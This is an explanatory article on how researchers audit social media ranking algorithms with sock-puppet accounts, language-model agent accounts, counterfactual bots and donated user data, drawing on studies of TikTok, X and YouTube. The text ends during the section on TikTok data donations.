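# Auditing social media feeds: sock puppets, data donation and the Bluesky dataset

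## What a feed does and what it means to say it affects people

A social media feed is the list of posts a person sees on opening a platform such as Facebook, TikTok or X (Twitter until 2023). Most large platforms use an algorithmic feed, in which a ranking algorithm selects and orders the posts for each user. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. For more than a decade, researchers, legislators and journalists have argued over whether algorithmic feeds spread falsehoods, favour one political side or drive people apart. Auditing a feed means checking such claims with evidence, which researchers gather by running their own accounts, collecting records from real users and conducting randomised experiments. Some now also study Bluesky, a younger network whose users choose among many feeds.

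### How a ranking algorithm builds a feed

The large platforms differ in detail but follow the same main steps, which the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2023) describes in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Scoring every post for every user would take too long, so a fast program first gathers a pool of candidates, typically a few hundred. A prediction model then estimates how likely the user is to like, share, reply to or finish watching each one, mostly from how similar users reacted to similar posts. The platform combines those estimates into a score, sorts the candidates by it, and then makes some adjustments, for instance to stop one author from filling the screen. It records what the user does next, and the model uses that record to make later predictions.

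X is the easiest platform to illustrate, because it has published code. In the version of March 2023, as Li and Gao (2026) describe it in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, each request for a feed drew about 1,500 candidates, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed. A neural network predicted the probability of each kind of reaction, and the score was a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of a reaction × predicted probability of that reaction)

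A reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5. A pleasant photograph with a 20% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a retweet and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.245. A provocative remark with a 2% chance of a like, a 0.5% chance of a retweet and a 2.5% chance of a reply scores about 0.35, so it ranks above the photograph. In August 2026 X published new weights, with the reply at 5.0. If the other two weights had stayed the same, the photograph would score 0.16 and the remark 0.14, reversing their order. The company decides how much each predicted behaviour is worth when it sets the weights.

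The current system still uses a weighted sum. The notes to its code (X, 2026) list fifteen predicted actions, including blocking, muting and reporting, which have negative weights and push a post down. X also says it has removed every hand-written feature from the system and uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, to determine relevance from each user's history.

### From publication to attitude

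Claims about how feeds affect people can concern any step in a sequence. Someone publishes a post, and the platform shows it to some users. The posts that appear on a person's screen are that person's exposure. The user clicks on, likes or answers a few of them, and some of those reactions lead the user to follow new accounts. Eventually, the user may come to think or feel something different.

Much is lost at each step between publishing a post and a user reacting to it. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, and Narayanan puts the share of recommended posts that get any reaction below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. Counts of published posts or likes are therefore poor measures of exposure.

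Suppose a user scrolls past 50 posts a day. On a chronological feed, 10 of them attack the opposing party, and on the algorithmic feed, 20 do. A researcher can establish that "the algorithm shows more partisan posts" by counting them. "The algorithm makes people more partisan" is a different claim, because the extra ten posts might harden the user's views, bore the user, or put the user off party politics altogether. Testing it requires measuring the views of people who got one feed and of otherwise similar people who got the other. Researchers could do this without recording any posts, and even a record of a million posts would not answer the question without a measure of opinion.

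*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used a browser extension to hold 243 users of X to the algorithmic feed for one week and the chronological feed for another, in random order. The algorithmic feed contained less news, and that news came from sources that were less extreme and less in line with the user's own politics. What participants reported about the platform and their news environment hardly changed. The study is good evidence that a feed can clearly change what people see without visibly changing them, but weak evidence that feeds don't affect attitudes, because a week is a short time in which to change anyone's mind.

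### Compared with what

An effect is a difference between two situations, so every claim about a feed's effect involves a comparison, even if the speaker doesn't state it. A study's estimand is the exact quantity it is designed to measure, including what the feed is compared with.

The size of a feed's effect depends on what the feed is compared with. If an algorithmic feed shows 20 partisan posts a day, a chronological feed 10 and a rival algorithm 25, the first algorithm doubles partisan exposure compared with the chronological feed and cuts it by a fifth compared with the rival. Compared with no feed, it is responsible for all 20 posts, though a person without a feed may watch partisan television instead. All three answers are correct, and they are useful to different people. The chronological comparison is useful in Europe, where the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms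 to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user. An engineer choosing between two scoring rules needs the comparison between algorithms. Li and Gao compared algorithms in a simulation of X and found that changing the scoring weights did little to narrow the advantage of posts linking to low-credibility sites, while holding a post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotes narrowed it considerably.

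Amplification is the usual name for this kind of difference when the outcome is reach. A ranking algorithm amplifies a type of content if the content reaches more people than it would have under a comparison feed. As a ratio:

amplification = impressions under the ranking algorithm ÷ impressions under the comparison feed

An impression here is one showing of a post to a user. In the example above, partisan posts have an amplification of 2 against the chronological feed and 0.8 against the rival algorithm. Many studies subtract one and report the result as a percentage, so 0% means no difference.

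Studies that report "amplification" measure it against quite different baselines, so their percentages are not directly comparable. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) used a random control group of nearly two million daily active accounts that Twitter kept on a chronological feed, and found that ranking favoured the mainstream right over the mainstream left in six of seven countries. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compares the algorithmic and chronological feeds of the same test accounts on X. This removes differences between accounts, but a like in one feed may change what the other shows. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) compares left-leaning and right-leaning test accounts with politically balanced ones, so its ratio measures how much an account's politics change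 its feed. An algorithm that promoted the same politician equally to everyone would score zero. *County-level Algorithmic Audit of Racial Bias in Twitter's Home Timeline* (Belli, Yee and colleagues, 2022) compares each author's reach with the median author's, so half of all authors are "amplified" by definition.

*Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention* (2024) raises the more basic worry that nobody can say what the right baseline would be. Even a chronological feed, which no model orders, depends on whom people follow, and people follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them. In *The Myth of "The Algorithm"*, another Knight Institute essay, Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich (2023) built a toy platform to show how much a comparison with the chronological feed can hide. A hundred accounts each post a random number every round, and a post is relevant to a user if its number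 is close to the user's own. The algorithm ranks posts by relevance but gives a few accounts an undeserved boost. Users have a 5% chance of following each account they see. After 50 rounds, Lum and Lazovich divided the favoured accounts' appearances in the algorithmic feed by their appearances in the chronological one.

If the boost had been constant, the ratio showed no amplification, however large the boost was, because the favoured accounts had already gained extra followers and the chronological feed favoured them too. If the algorithm had been fair for the first 50 rounds and then introduced a large boost, the ratio was about four. If the boost had shrunk over time, the ratio could fall below one, as if the algorithm had disadvantaged the favoured accounts. Real people do not follow at random, so the sizes of these errors mean little for any actual platform, but their direction carries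 over wherever past ranking has won some accounts their followers. A chronological comparison measures what ranking adds today, given the follows that already exist. That is the right quantity to estimate for a user deciding whether to switch feeds now, but not for a historian asking what ten years of ranking did to public debate. For plainly harmful material, Lum and Lazovich would drop the baseline and count how many people saw it.

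The effect of changing a feed also depends on how many people switch. An experiment typically changes the feeds of a sample of users, while a law would change everyone's at once. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, used retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022 to simulate a chronological feed for growing shares of users. When everyone switched, each user's attention spread over more accounts, the audiences of different camps overlapped more, and retweets fell modestly. Meta's experiment on individual Facebook and Instagram users had found no detectable change in polarisation from the same switch. Both findings can hold, because shared audiences and personal attitudes are different outcomes. The simulation is weaker evidence than the experiment. Its monthly segregation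 figures correlated only moderately with the real ones (0.61), and it assumes politicians' posts stay the same, though politicians would surely post differently if the feed changed.

### What polarisation means

Affective polarisation is the gap between a person's warmth towards their own political side and their warmth towards the other. Surveys often measure it with a thermometer scale from 0 to 100. Someone who gives their own party 80 and the opposing party 20 has a gap of 60. If a month of hostile posts lowers the opposing party's score to 10, the gap grows to 70. The gap shrinks if the person feels colder towards their own party, so a fall in affective polarisation does not necessarily mean they feel warmer towards opponents.

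Polarisation of opinions, also called issue polarisation, is the distance between people's positions on matters such as taxation or immigration. It can stay the same even when opinions change a lot. For example, if a feed moved supporters of both parties two points to the right on immigration, the distance between the parties would not change. Two camps may also agree on most policies and still detest each other, so a study that finds no effect on issue polarisation has not ruled out an effect on hostility, or vice versa. Audience segregation, which describes who reads whom, is different from both kinds of polarisation.

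### The loop between user and algorithm

The steps from publication to attitude form a feedback loop. When a user answers an angry post, the predicted chance that they will answer another rises, so the feed shows them more angry posts. This gives them more chances to reply and to follow the authors, whose posts then enter the candidate pool and also appear in the chronological feed. Authors notice which posts spread and write more like them. After a few months, the user's taste, the algorithm and the authors have all shaped the feed, and their contributions can't be separated using the record of clicks. Narayanan thinks the familiar debate over whether Twitter's users are negative or its algorithm rewards negativity is badly posed, because the behaviour emerges from the two together.

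The loop is one reason why comparing people who happen to use different feeds can be misleading. People who choose a feed already differ from those who do not in their politics, interests and time spent online. The resulting error, called selection bias, can make a feed seem to have produced the opinions that led people to choose it.

Small changes to a feed's code can also have large effects once posts pass from user to user, so the size of a change is not a reliable guide to the size of its effect. In a simulation by Narayanan, a 10% cut in the chance that users saw a post barely changed its total reach, while a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold.

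### Why outsiders cannot read the answer off the platform

For a long time, secrecy was the obvious obstacle to auditing a feed, but X now discloses more. In January 2026 the company published code without the weights, the training data or the trained model, and researchers told Engadget that nobody could audit the feed with that release (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). The August 2026 release went much further and included the weights, the filters and the core ranking code. X's head of product said that outsiders could run parts of the system themselves, according to the TechCrunch report in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The published code may not keep matching the running system. Social Media Today pointed out that X never gave its 2023 release the regular updates that its owner, Elon Musk, had promised.

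Even complete and current code would not reveal most of the chain, because what a person sees also depends on that person's history, the accounts they follow and everything other people have posted in the past few hours. The missing record is an impression log, which lists which post the platform showed to which user, when and in what position. X's production logs remain closed, so Li and Gao had to rebuild the algorithm and test it in a simulation. Unlike a newspaper's front page, each personalised feed is unique and its user normally sees it alone, as Bodo, Helberger and colleagues (2017) stressed in *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis*, so neither a neighbour nor a regulator knows what anyone else is being shown. Even if a platform opened its impression logs, they would not show how the feed affected people. They contain no survey answers, and they record what happened under the feed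 a person had but not what would have happened under another.

Researchers outside the companies have had to produce the missing records themselves, using accounts they control or the help of willing users, or else alter people's feeds and ask them questions afterwards. On Bluesky, by contrast, posts, follows and likes are public, and anyone can build a feed for others to use, as Kleppmann, Frazee and colleagues (2024) explain in *Bluesky and the AT Protocol*.

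## Sock-puppet audits

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers open accounts on a platform, control everything those accounts do, and record what the platform shows them. The name comes from the term for a false online identity. Researchers can make two puppets differ in only one way, so a consistent difference between their feeds points to that as the cause. This is harder to establish with real users, who differ in age, friends, tastes and history all at once. Because the researchers see the posts that reach the screen, they can also measure exposure directly, without the company's help.

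### The steps of an audit

In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, Yan and Wu (2026) tested whether TikTok orders the comments under a video differently for left-leaning and right-leaning users. They created 25 accounts with the profiles of people in their early twenties, and assigned ten to the left, ten to the right and five to a control group with no history.

TikTok has no information about a new account's politics, so Yan and Wu had to train their partisan accounts. In a pilot, accounts passively watched many partisan election videos, but their recommendations did not become meaningfully political. Yan and Wu then tried a stronger signal by having each account search by name for five partisan channels, such as MSNBC or Fox News, and watch ten videos from each, every day for three days.

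Before measuring anything, the researchers checked that this training had worked. They collected about 60 recommended videos per account and labelled each by its politics. An account passed if more than 35% of its recommendations were political and its own side's videos outnumbered the other's. Seventeen of the 20 passed, four of them after extra training. On average, the left-leaning accounts that passed received 45% left-leaning videos and 5% right-leaning ones, while the right-leaning accounts received 41% right-leaning videos and 6% left-leaning ones.

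The 17 trained accounts and the five controls then opened the same 65 politically neutral election videos, while a script recorded the first 50 comments in the order TikTok displayed them. Even accounts with identical training rarely see identical pages, so a difference between left- and right-leaning accounts matters only if it exceeds the differences within each group. Yan and Wu found that every account saw nearly the same set of comments, but under roughly a quarter of the videos, the order differed clearly more between groups than within them.

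Each choice in an audit affects what the result means. Dropping the three accounts that failed the check makes sense here, because an account that TikTok does not treat as partisan cannot be used to measure how TikTok treats partisans. The same rule would bias an audit of how readily TikTok gives people partisan feeds, because it would exclude the accounts that did not get one.

### The TikTok election audit

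Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues applied these steps on a much larger scale in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (*Nature*, 2026). Every week from 30 April 2024 until the election, they created 21 TikTok accounts, three for each of seven conditions. Six conditions combined Democratic or Republican training with a location in New York, Texas or Georgia. Accounts in the seventh were located in Georgia and received no training.

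During training, an account watched up to 400 videos, for one minute each, from eight channels aligned with its party. The researchers had paired Democratic and Republican channels with similar numbers of followers and likes, so that differences in popularity would not affect the comparison. After a day's pause, the account spent six days on For You, TikTok's algorithmic feed, watching each video for up to ten seconds.

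In 27 weeks the team attempted 567 runs and kept 323. To be kept, an account had to record at least 150 videos and have a partner with the opposite training that did the same. The team had planned a threshold of 500 but lowered it because accounts collected fewer videos than expected. The kept runs yielded 284,093 recommendations.

Three language models labelled the videos from their transcripts, deciding by majority vote whether each was political, whether it concerned the election, and whether it was for or against either party or neutral. The main results rest on the 40,264 videos that had transcripts, 22.8% of the different videos recommended. As a check, annotators watched random samples of 2,000 videos without transcripts from each side's recommendations. They found less political content there, but no significant difference in the partisan mix of the political videos. This reasonably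 supports the findings on the balance between the parties, but the transcript figures can't be taken as the share of politics in a whole TikTok feed. The method also misses all political videos in Spanish.

Each account's political recommendations received a score:

score = share that is Republican-aligned − share that is Democratic-aligned

A video that praises Republicans or attacks Democrats counts as Republican-aligned, and one that praises Democrats or attacks Republicans counts as Democratic-aligned. The score runs from −1, when every political video is Democratic-aligned, to +1, when every one is Republican-aligned.

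Both groups of accounts mostly received videos from their own side. Republican-trained accounts received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic-trained accounts did from theirs (one passage of the paper gives 11.8%). Democratic-trained accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side than Republican-trained accounts did.

Some invented percentages show how these gaps combine. Suppose 70% of a Republican account's political videos agree with it and 10% oppose it, for a score of +0.60. A Democratic account with 58.5% and 17.5% scores −0.41. The skew is how much further the Republican score is from zero, here 0.19. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the skew as the Republican mean score minus the Democratic one, but that would give 1.01 here, and a large positive number even on a platform that treated both parties equally. Their reported value of about 0.2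 fits the difference in distance from zero, and also suggests that the 11.5% and 7.5% are percentage points.

Most of the videos that accounts received from the other side attacked the accounts' own party. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of the partisan videos that Democratic accounts received, and anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of those that Republican accounts received. Praise for the opposing party was rare, at 2.9% for Democratic accounts and 2.3% for Republican accounts.

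Differences in popularity between Republican and Democratic videos did not appear to explain TikTok's Republican skew that year. The researchers tested this with counterfactual models, which are simulated feeds that depend on engagement alone. For each week, they pooled the videos their accounts had received so far and drew random feeds from the pool, favouring videos with more plays, likes, shares or followers. Some versions also favoured recent videos, and others used likes or comments per view. There were 39 such models according to the methods section and 48 according to the main text. None came close to the real skew of about 0.2, and many leaned Democratic. The Republican advantage on a combined score of the public measures would have had to be 9.4 times as large to explain the skew.

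These models are good evidence against popularity, as measured by the public counters, as the explanation. They cannot account for how long people watched each video, because TikTok does not publish that. Ibrahim and colleagues write that the mechanism, which could be the algorithm's rules, the supply of content or something else, "cannot be determined from our data".

One possible cause is the audit's choice of training channels. Eight of the twelve Democratic channels belonged to office holders, whereas the Republican ones leaned towards independent creators. If TikTok groups users by the kind of creator they watch, regardless of party, it could send Republican-trained accounts more partisan material without any rule that favours Republicans. Both sets of trained accounts received more content from their own side than the untrained accounts did, but the difference was much clearer for the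 Republican ones. Either the Republican training was the stronger signal or TikTok responds more strongly to Republican interest, and the results fit both explanations.

An earlier audit by several of the same researchers, *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, used 360 accounts and found a leftward skew, so the method does not automatically produce a Republican lean.

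Ibrahim and colleagues also surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say their feeds had started showing more content from their own side. This agrees with the audit but is weak evidence for it, because respondents had to recall a whole year that extended past the election, and 55% of them were Republicans.

The press went much further than the evidence. IBTimes UK's *'The Election Was Rigged'* (2026) reported the study under a headline claiming that algorithms pushed Trump to victory. The audit recorded the feeds of week-old accounts with a declared age of 22 to 24, and did not measure anyone's opinions or votes.

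### Changing one signal at a time on X

The TikTok audit compared how the platform responded to two kinds of viewing behaviour. A platform may also treat people differently because of who they appear to be. Testing that requires accounts that behave alike but appear to belong to different people, which is the purpose of the language-model agents in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*.

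The researchers used census data and a Pew Research Center classification of American political types to write 14 personas, each a text giving a person's age, gender, race, education, home and politics. They ran 1,120 X accounts, 80 per persona, from 5 to 28 November 2024. For every post on the screen, they used the language model GPT-4o to decide, based on the persona, whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. Within each persona, 20 accounts had a profile that matched the text. In each of the other three groups of 20, the researchers changed one thing that X could see or infer: the age, the gender suggested by the display name, or the location. The persona text given to GPT-4o stayed the same.

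The quantity they estimate is the response to a signal with behaviour held fixed:

Δ<sub>π</sub>(s₁, s₀) = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

Here π is the account's rule for reacting to posts, S is the signal that X receives, and Y is an outcome such as the share of toxic posts in the feed. E is the average over many accounts. Suppose accounts with a progressive persona see 5% toxic posts when their profiles list an age of 25, and 6% when they list 55. Then Δ is one percentage point, and the age on the profile caused the difference. An audit that compares a real 25-year-old with a real 55-year-old changes both π and S, so a difference between their feeds could come from the age or from the different clicks.

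Fixed behaviour means that the agents follow the same rule, though their clicks may differ. If the older profile receives different posts, its agent reacts to those posts, and X adjusts the feed in turn. Δ therefore includes the effect of this feedback loop over 24 days, which is usually what an auditor wants to know.

Averaged over all personas, the signals had little effect. Of 18 estimates (three signals for each of six kinds of content), two were statistically significant at the usual threshold. Older personas saw slightly more toxic posts, and personas in more urban locations saw fewer polarising ones. Neither result remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

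The averages may hide effects that cancel out. When the researchers estimated each persona separately, 26 of 252 coefficients were significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance, and joint tests rejected the hypothesis that the signals had no effect on any persona. After the same profile change, one kind of user seems to see more of a type of content and another kind less. With 20 accounts in each group, this result needs further testing, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory.

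Comparing X's two feeds, which each account visited equally often, gave much clearer results. The last three columns show how much larger or smaller a content type's share was in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one.

| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | All accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
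| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Toxic posts had the largest percentage increase, 39%, but from a low base. Per hundred posts, the algorithmic feed held about one and a half more toxic posts, about three and a half more right-leaning posts and more than five more political posts. Right-leaning posts rose by similar amounts for both camps, which does not look like personalisation to each user's taste. The figures reflect the whole switch of feed, not ranking alone, because the algorithmic feed also draws on accounts the user does not follow. The weeks after a presidential election are also an unusual time on X.

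### Counterfactual bots on YouTube

Neither of these audits measures what a real person would have watched without the recommendations. Researchers studying YouTube encountered this problem early. *Systematic review* (Yesilada and Lewandowsky, 2022) examined 23 studies of whether YouTube's recommendations lead to extremist, false or otherwise problematic videos. Fourteen implicated the recommender, seven had mixed results and two did not implicate it. Only four of the 23 accounted for personalisation.

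Suppose an auditor's account follows YouTube's suggestions and 30% of the videos are far-right. The suggestions raised that share if a viewer with the same history would have chosen 10% on their own, and lowered it if they would have chosen 50%. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) used the records of real viewers to make this comparison, which the audit alone lacks.

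The researchers started from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing Nielsen had recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. They selected 125 viewing histories, 32 of them centrist and the rest heavy in far-right videos, and cut each to 120 videos. In early 2023, four accounts watched the first 60 videos of a history in the same order, so that YouTube had the same viewing record for each. One account then continued replaying what the real person had watched. Of the other three, one always took the top suggestion in the sidebar, one took a random suggestion from the sidebar, and one took a random suggestion from the homepage. The researchers repeated this up to three times per history, because even identical accounts receive different recommendations.

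They scored each video by the politics of its channel and calculated:

preference = partisanship of the real person's videos − partisanship of the rule-following account's videos

A positive number means the person watched more partisan material than YouTube would have served, and the number was positive for all three rules. The gap was small for centrist viewers and widened as the share of far-right videos in the history grew. The homepage pulled viewers towards the centre more than the sidebar did.

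A further experiment tested whether YouTube's recommendations keep reflecting a user's old viewing habits after those habits change. Accounts with far-right viewing histories switched to watching what a centrist would watch. Far-right recommendations nearly disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, regardless of how long the earlier history was. The homepage changed more slowly, especially for accounts with long histories, and still included a few far-right recommendations after 90 videos.

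This was the best evidence of its time against the story that YouTube's algorithm radicalises ordinary viewers, but "preference" is too strong a word. The real people in the panel were already using YouTube and presumably found some of their later videos through its suggestions, so the subtraction counts some of the algorithm's influence as their preference. The design measures only what happens over the next 60 videos if a person with a given history lets YouTube make every choice. It also covers only the period after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 to recommend less borderline content. Hosseinmardi and colleagues accept that earlier findings of harm may have been right at the time.

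### What happens when someone repeats an audit

An audit describes one platform over a few weeks, so its value depends partly on whether someone else can run it again. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat two earlier studies of what makes TikTok personalise a feed, and borrowed measures from a third. The work took about nine person-months. One study had published incomplete code, and the link to the other's code no longer worked. The papers left out details such as how long accounts should watch each video. In some set-ups, accounts had watched the videos they supposedly liked for less time than the others.

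TikTok had changed too. About one item in four was now an advertisement and one in twenty a livestream, and the page structure changed several times during the work. One of the original studies had trained accounts on a sports event that was long over. Mosnar and colleagues rewrote the software and chose new topics, so their early 2025 audit was related to the original studies but not an exact copy.

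The earlier studies had found that following a creator influenced recommendations most, and that watching a video had about as much effect as liking it. Mosnar and colleagues found that watching had the strongest effect, which increased when an account watched a video several times. Roughly a third of the recommended videos matched an account's declared interests, consistent with the 30–50% reported in one of the earlier studies.

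The team used European data protection law to request TikTok's records of their accounts. The watch histories matched almost exactly, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for ordinary accounts on TikTok's website, but not for actions in the mobile app. TikTok's algorithm may never have received the signals that the audit found to be weak, so their weakness may not mean that TikTok had changed its algorithm.

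The choice of measure mattered just as much. When Mosnar and colleagues measured the share of hashtags that accounts' videos had in common, the overlap between accounts in different countries was about a tenth of that between accounts in the same country. When they instead counted two videos as similar if they shared any hashtag, the gap was much smaller, at roughly 65% for accounts in different countries and 80–90% for accounts in the same country.

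Ibrahim and colleagues could not extend their audit of the 2024 election because TikTok stepped up its removal of automated accounts after 11 November. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a repeat, with 68 accounts run in September 2025 and January 2026. Each account watched, liked and bookmarked videos that a language model classified as fitting its assigned interests. Accounts trained on one side of US politics received mostly content from that side, with no significant difference between left and right. Four accounts assigned an equal interest in both sides received mainly videos opposing right-wing politics. Their feeds went from about −0.7 to −0.8 on a scale from −1 (all opposing) to +1 (all supporting).

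The audits differ too much to treat this apparent reversal of the 2024 result as a real one. Their training, labels and measures were different, and four accounts is a very small group. The Republicans were also in office by then, so the supply of videos attacking them may have grown. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the United States may explain the lean. Until a study with the same design finds the skew again, it is safest to treat what Ibrahim and colleagues found as specific to the 2024 campaign.

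Pecher and colleagues also show how much results depend on the topic. Accounts trained on climate change, vaccines or the flat earth also reacted to cooking videos when these appeared, and cooking gradually took over their feeds. In 15 days, the eight climate accounts together received six videos on climate, while the eight politics accounts received 5,117 on politics.

In Yan and Wu's failed pilot in 2025, passive watching on TikTok did not produce a political feed. It did for Ibrahim and colleagues a year earlier, and their trained accounts clearly differed from the untrained ones. The amount of watching, the device or a change at TikTok could each explain the difference. An audit that reports no personalisation therefore needs evidence that the platform registered the training, because an algorithm that learned nothing from it would produce the same result as one that treats accounts even-handedly.

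### Whether puppets need to behave like people

Critics object that sock puppets imitate real users poorly, and auditors largely agree. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of the advertising that TikTok shows to minors, lists its limitations. It covered four topics in one location over ten days. Every account was new and had a single interest, whereas real teenagers have several overlapping interests. Even at this scale, the audit needed powerful computers to analyse videos as they played and people to monitor the accounts throughout.

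Real users also leave traces on other websites, which ordinary puppets do not. In *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026) had 100 accounts visit news articles on other sites before opening YouTube. The recommendations moved closer to known false claims in a browser that allowed tracking, but not in one that blocked it. The shift was tiny and the results are preliminary, but they suggest that a puppet that only uses the platform may receive a different feed from a person who also browses other sites.

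Some auditors reply that realism is not the aim. In *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025) used Twitter accounts that followed others but never liked or posted. They ran them during the 2022 US midterm elections to measure the algorithm's default recommendations before any clicks could change them. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) also counts the absence of user activity as an advantage. The defence is sound for that purpose. Duskin and colleagues found that the algorithmic feed moved content slightly to the right for every group, but that the politics of the accounts a user followed usually mattered more, so an audit that gave every puppet the same follows would have missed the larger influence.

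They also argue that silence is normal, since the least active three quarters of Twitter users typically post nothing in a month. This argument is weaker, because people who never post still like things, open replies and linger, and the platform learns from all of it. The accounts used by Ibrahim and colleagues had a similar defect. They watched every recommended video for up to ten seconds, so their viewing time could not show TikTok which videos they preferred.

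Counterfactual bots replay the videos a real person chose, but they cannot respond to what YouTube recommends. If YouTube offers something the person would have loved, the bot still follows the script. Language-model agents can respond to whatever appears, but their responses are a model's approximation of what a person would do.

According to the agent audit of X, its agents need not be faithful copies of people. All accounts with a given persona must follow the same rule and act realistically enough for X to personalise their feeds. Any constant quirk of GPT-4o then affects both groups being compared and cancels when one result is subtracted from the other. This is a good argument for measuring the effect of a profile signal, but the quirk cancels only if it adds the same amount to both results. Suppose that GPT-4o reacts to hostile posts less often than a real progressive would, and that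 X sends more of them to older profiles. The real person would react and receive still more, while the agent would not, so the audit would understate the effect of age. Subtraction does not remove this error because it depends on what each group sees.

The argument does not cover amplification, and the researchers accept that GPT-4o's habits may have influenced the amplification figures. The instructions told agents to act on at least one post in five. By Narayanan's estimate, that made them at least twenty times as responsive as real users on most platforms. Reading the replies also counted as an action. An agent playing a progressive might open the replies under posts that insult progressives, and X might treat this as interest. That could account for some of the 80% rise in toxic posts shown to left-leaning accounts, and the audit does not rule it out.

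Language-model agents address the criticism that sock puppets follow crude scripts, but they are still not people. To find out how much this matters, researchers would have to compare the agents' feeds with those of similar real users, using records that only the users or the company can supply. On Bluesky, they could also run puppets on a feed whose code is public and check the results against what the code does.

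How realistic an audit's accounts need to be depends on the claim being tested. An audit can show that X reacts to a birth date using accounts that are merely consistent. But a claim that the average progressive sees 80% more toxic posts requires accounts that behave like the average progressive, and no audit described here has shown that its accounts do.

### Attitudes

Sock puppets cannot measure changes in people's attitudes. Ibrahim and colleagues state that they studied differences in content, not affective polarisation or any other change in belief. A scripted account has no warmth towards either party. A researcher could ask a language-model agent to rate both parties from 0 to 100 at the start and end of the month, but the persona on X was a fixed text that GPT-4o read afresh with every post. Letting the agents' politics drift would have removed the constant behaviour that isolates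 the effect of a signal. Any drift would also show only the model's prediction of how people change, which is itself in dispute.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* used human participants instead of sock puppets. The researchers gave some people YouTube suggestions that mostly matched the video they had just watched and gave others a balanced mix, then measured the effect on their political attitudes.

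## Data donation and other records from real users

Real users have years of follows, likes and scrolling that the platform has already used to build their feeds, a history that auditors struggle to give a sock puppet. In data donation, users voluntarily give researchers their own platform records. They can send an export of their data, install a browser extension that copies the feed as it loads, or let software capture their screens.

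### Exports, extensions and screen capture

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and most large platforms now offer it as a download. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues, 2023) describes TikTok's version, which lists the web address of every video the person watched and the time it started, along with their likes, searches, shares, comments and follows. One file can cover several years, including the time before the person heard of the study, when it could not have changed how they behaved.

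Data exports omit different things on different platforms. TikTok plays one video at a time, so its watch history is close to a record of what the person was shown, including videos they skipped after a second. It does not record how long they watched, or whether a video came from For You, the feed of followed accounts or a search. On platforms that show several posts at once, a list of likes, replies and clicks omits everything the person scrolled past, which is nearly the whole feed because users react to so few of the posts they see.

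A browser extension is a small program that runs inside the browser. It can copy every post that loads, in order, including the ones the user ignores, and log what the user clicks. It can also change the page, which lets researchers run experiments. But it collects nothing from the phone app or from before it was installed. The two extension studies described below recruited online workers who used Chrome and knew that researchers were recording their feeds.

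Screen capture works inside phone apps, where browser extensions cannot run. The volunteer records the screen while scrolling, or installs an app that takes a screenshot every few seconds. The screenshots preserve the layout, the advertisements and the position of each post. But a screenshot every five seconds can miss a post that is on screen for only two seconds, and researchers have to identify the posts in each image. Screenshots can also capture bank balances and messages from friends who never agreed to take part. People who accept that are probably less worried about privacy than most users.

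### What 347 TikTok users donated

In January and February 2022, Zannettou and colleagues recruited 347 TikTok users through a tweet and Facebook advertisements. They paid $5 for a watch history, up to $11 for other records and $4 for answering a survey. Their software removed private messages, profile details and device information before the data left the donor's device. Almost all donors shared nearly all of the remaining data. The files recorded 9.2 million views of 4.9 million different videos, which the team analysed in a 2024 paper.

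Some people cheated to get the payment. The team compared every pair of watch histories and found 31 that repeated an earlier donation under a new email address. They also looked up the videos on TikTok, because an invented history would contain links that don't work, and found at least 70% of the videos in every file.

The export gives only the time each video started, so the researchers inferred how long people watched from the gap before the next video. They counted gaps of more than 105 seconds as breaks. By this measure, the median donor watched about 90 videos and spent 27 minutes on TikTok a day, and donors left 55% of videos before the end. Daily viewing roughly doubled over a donor's first 80 active days, while the share of videos watched to the end stayed flat.

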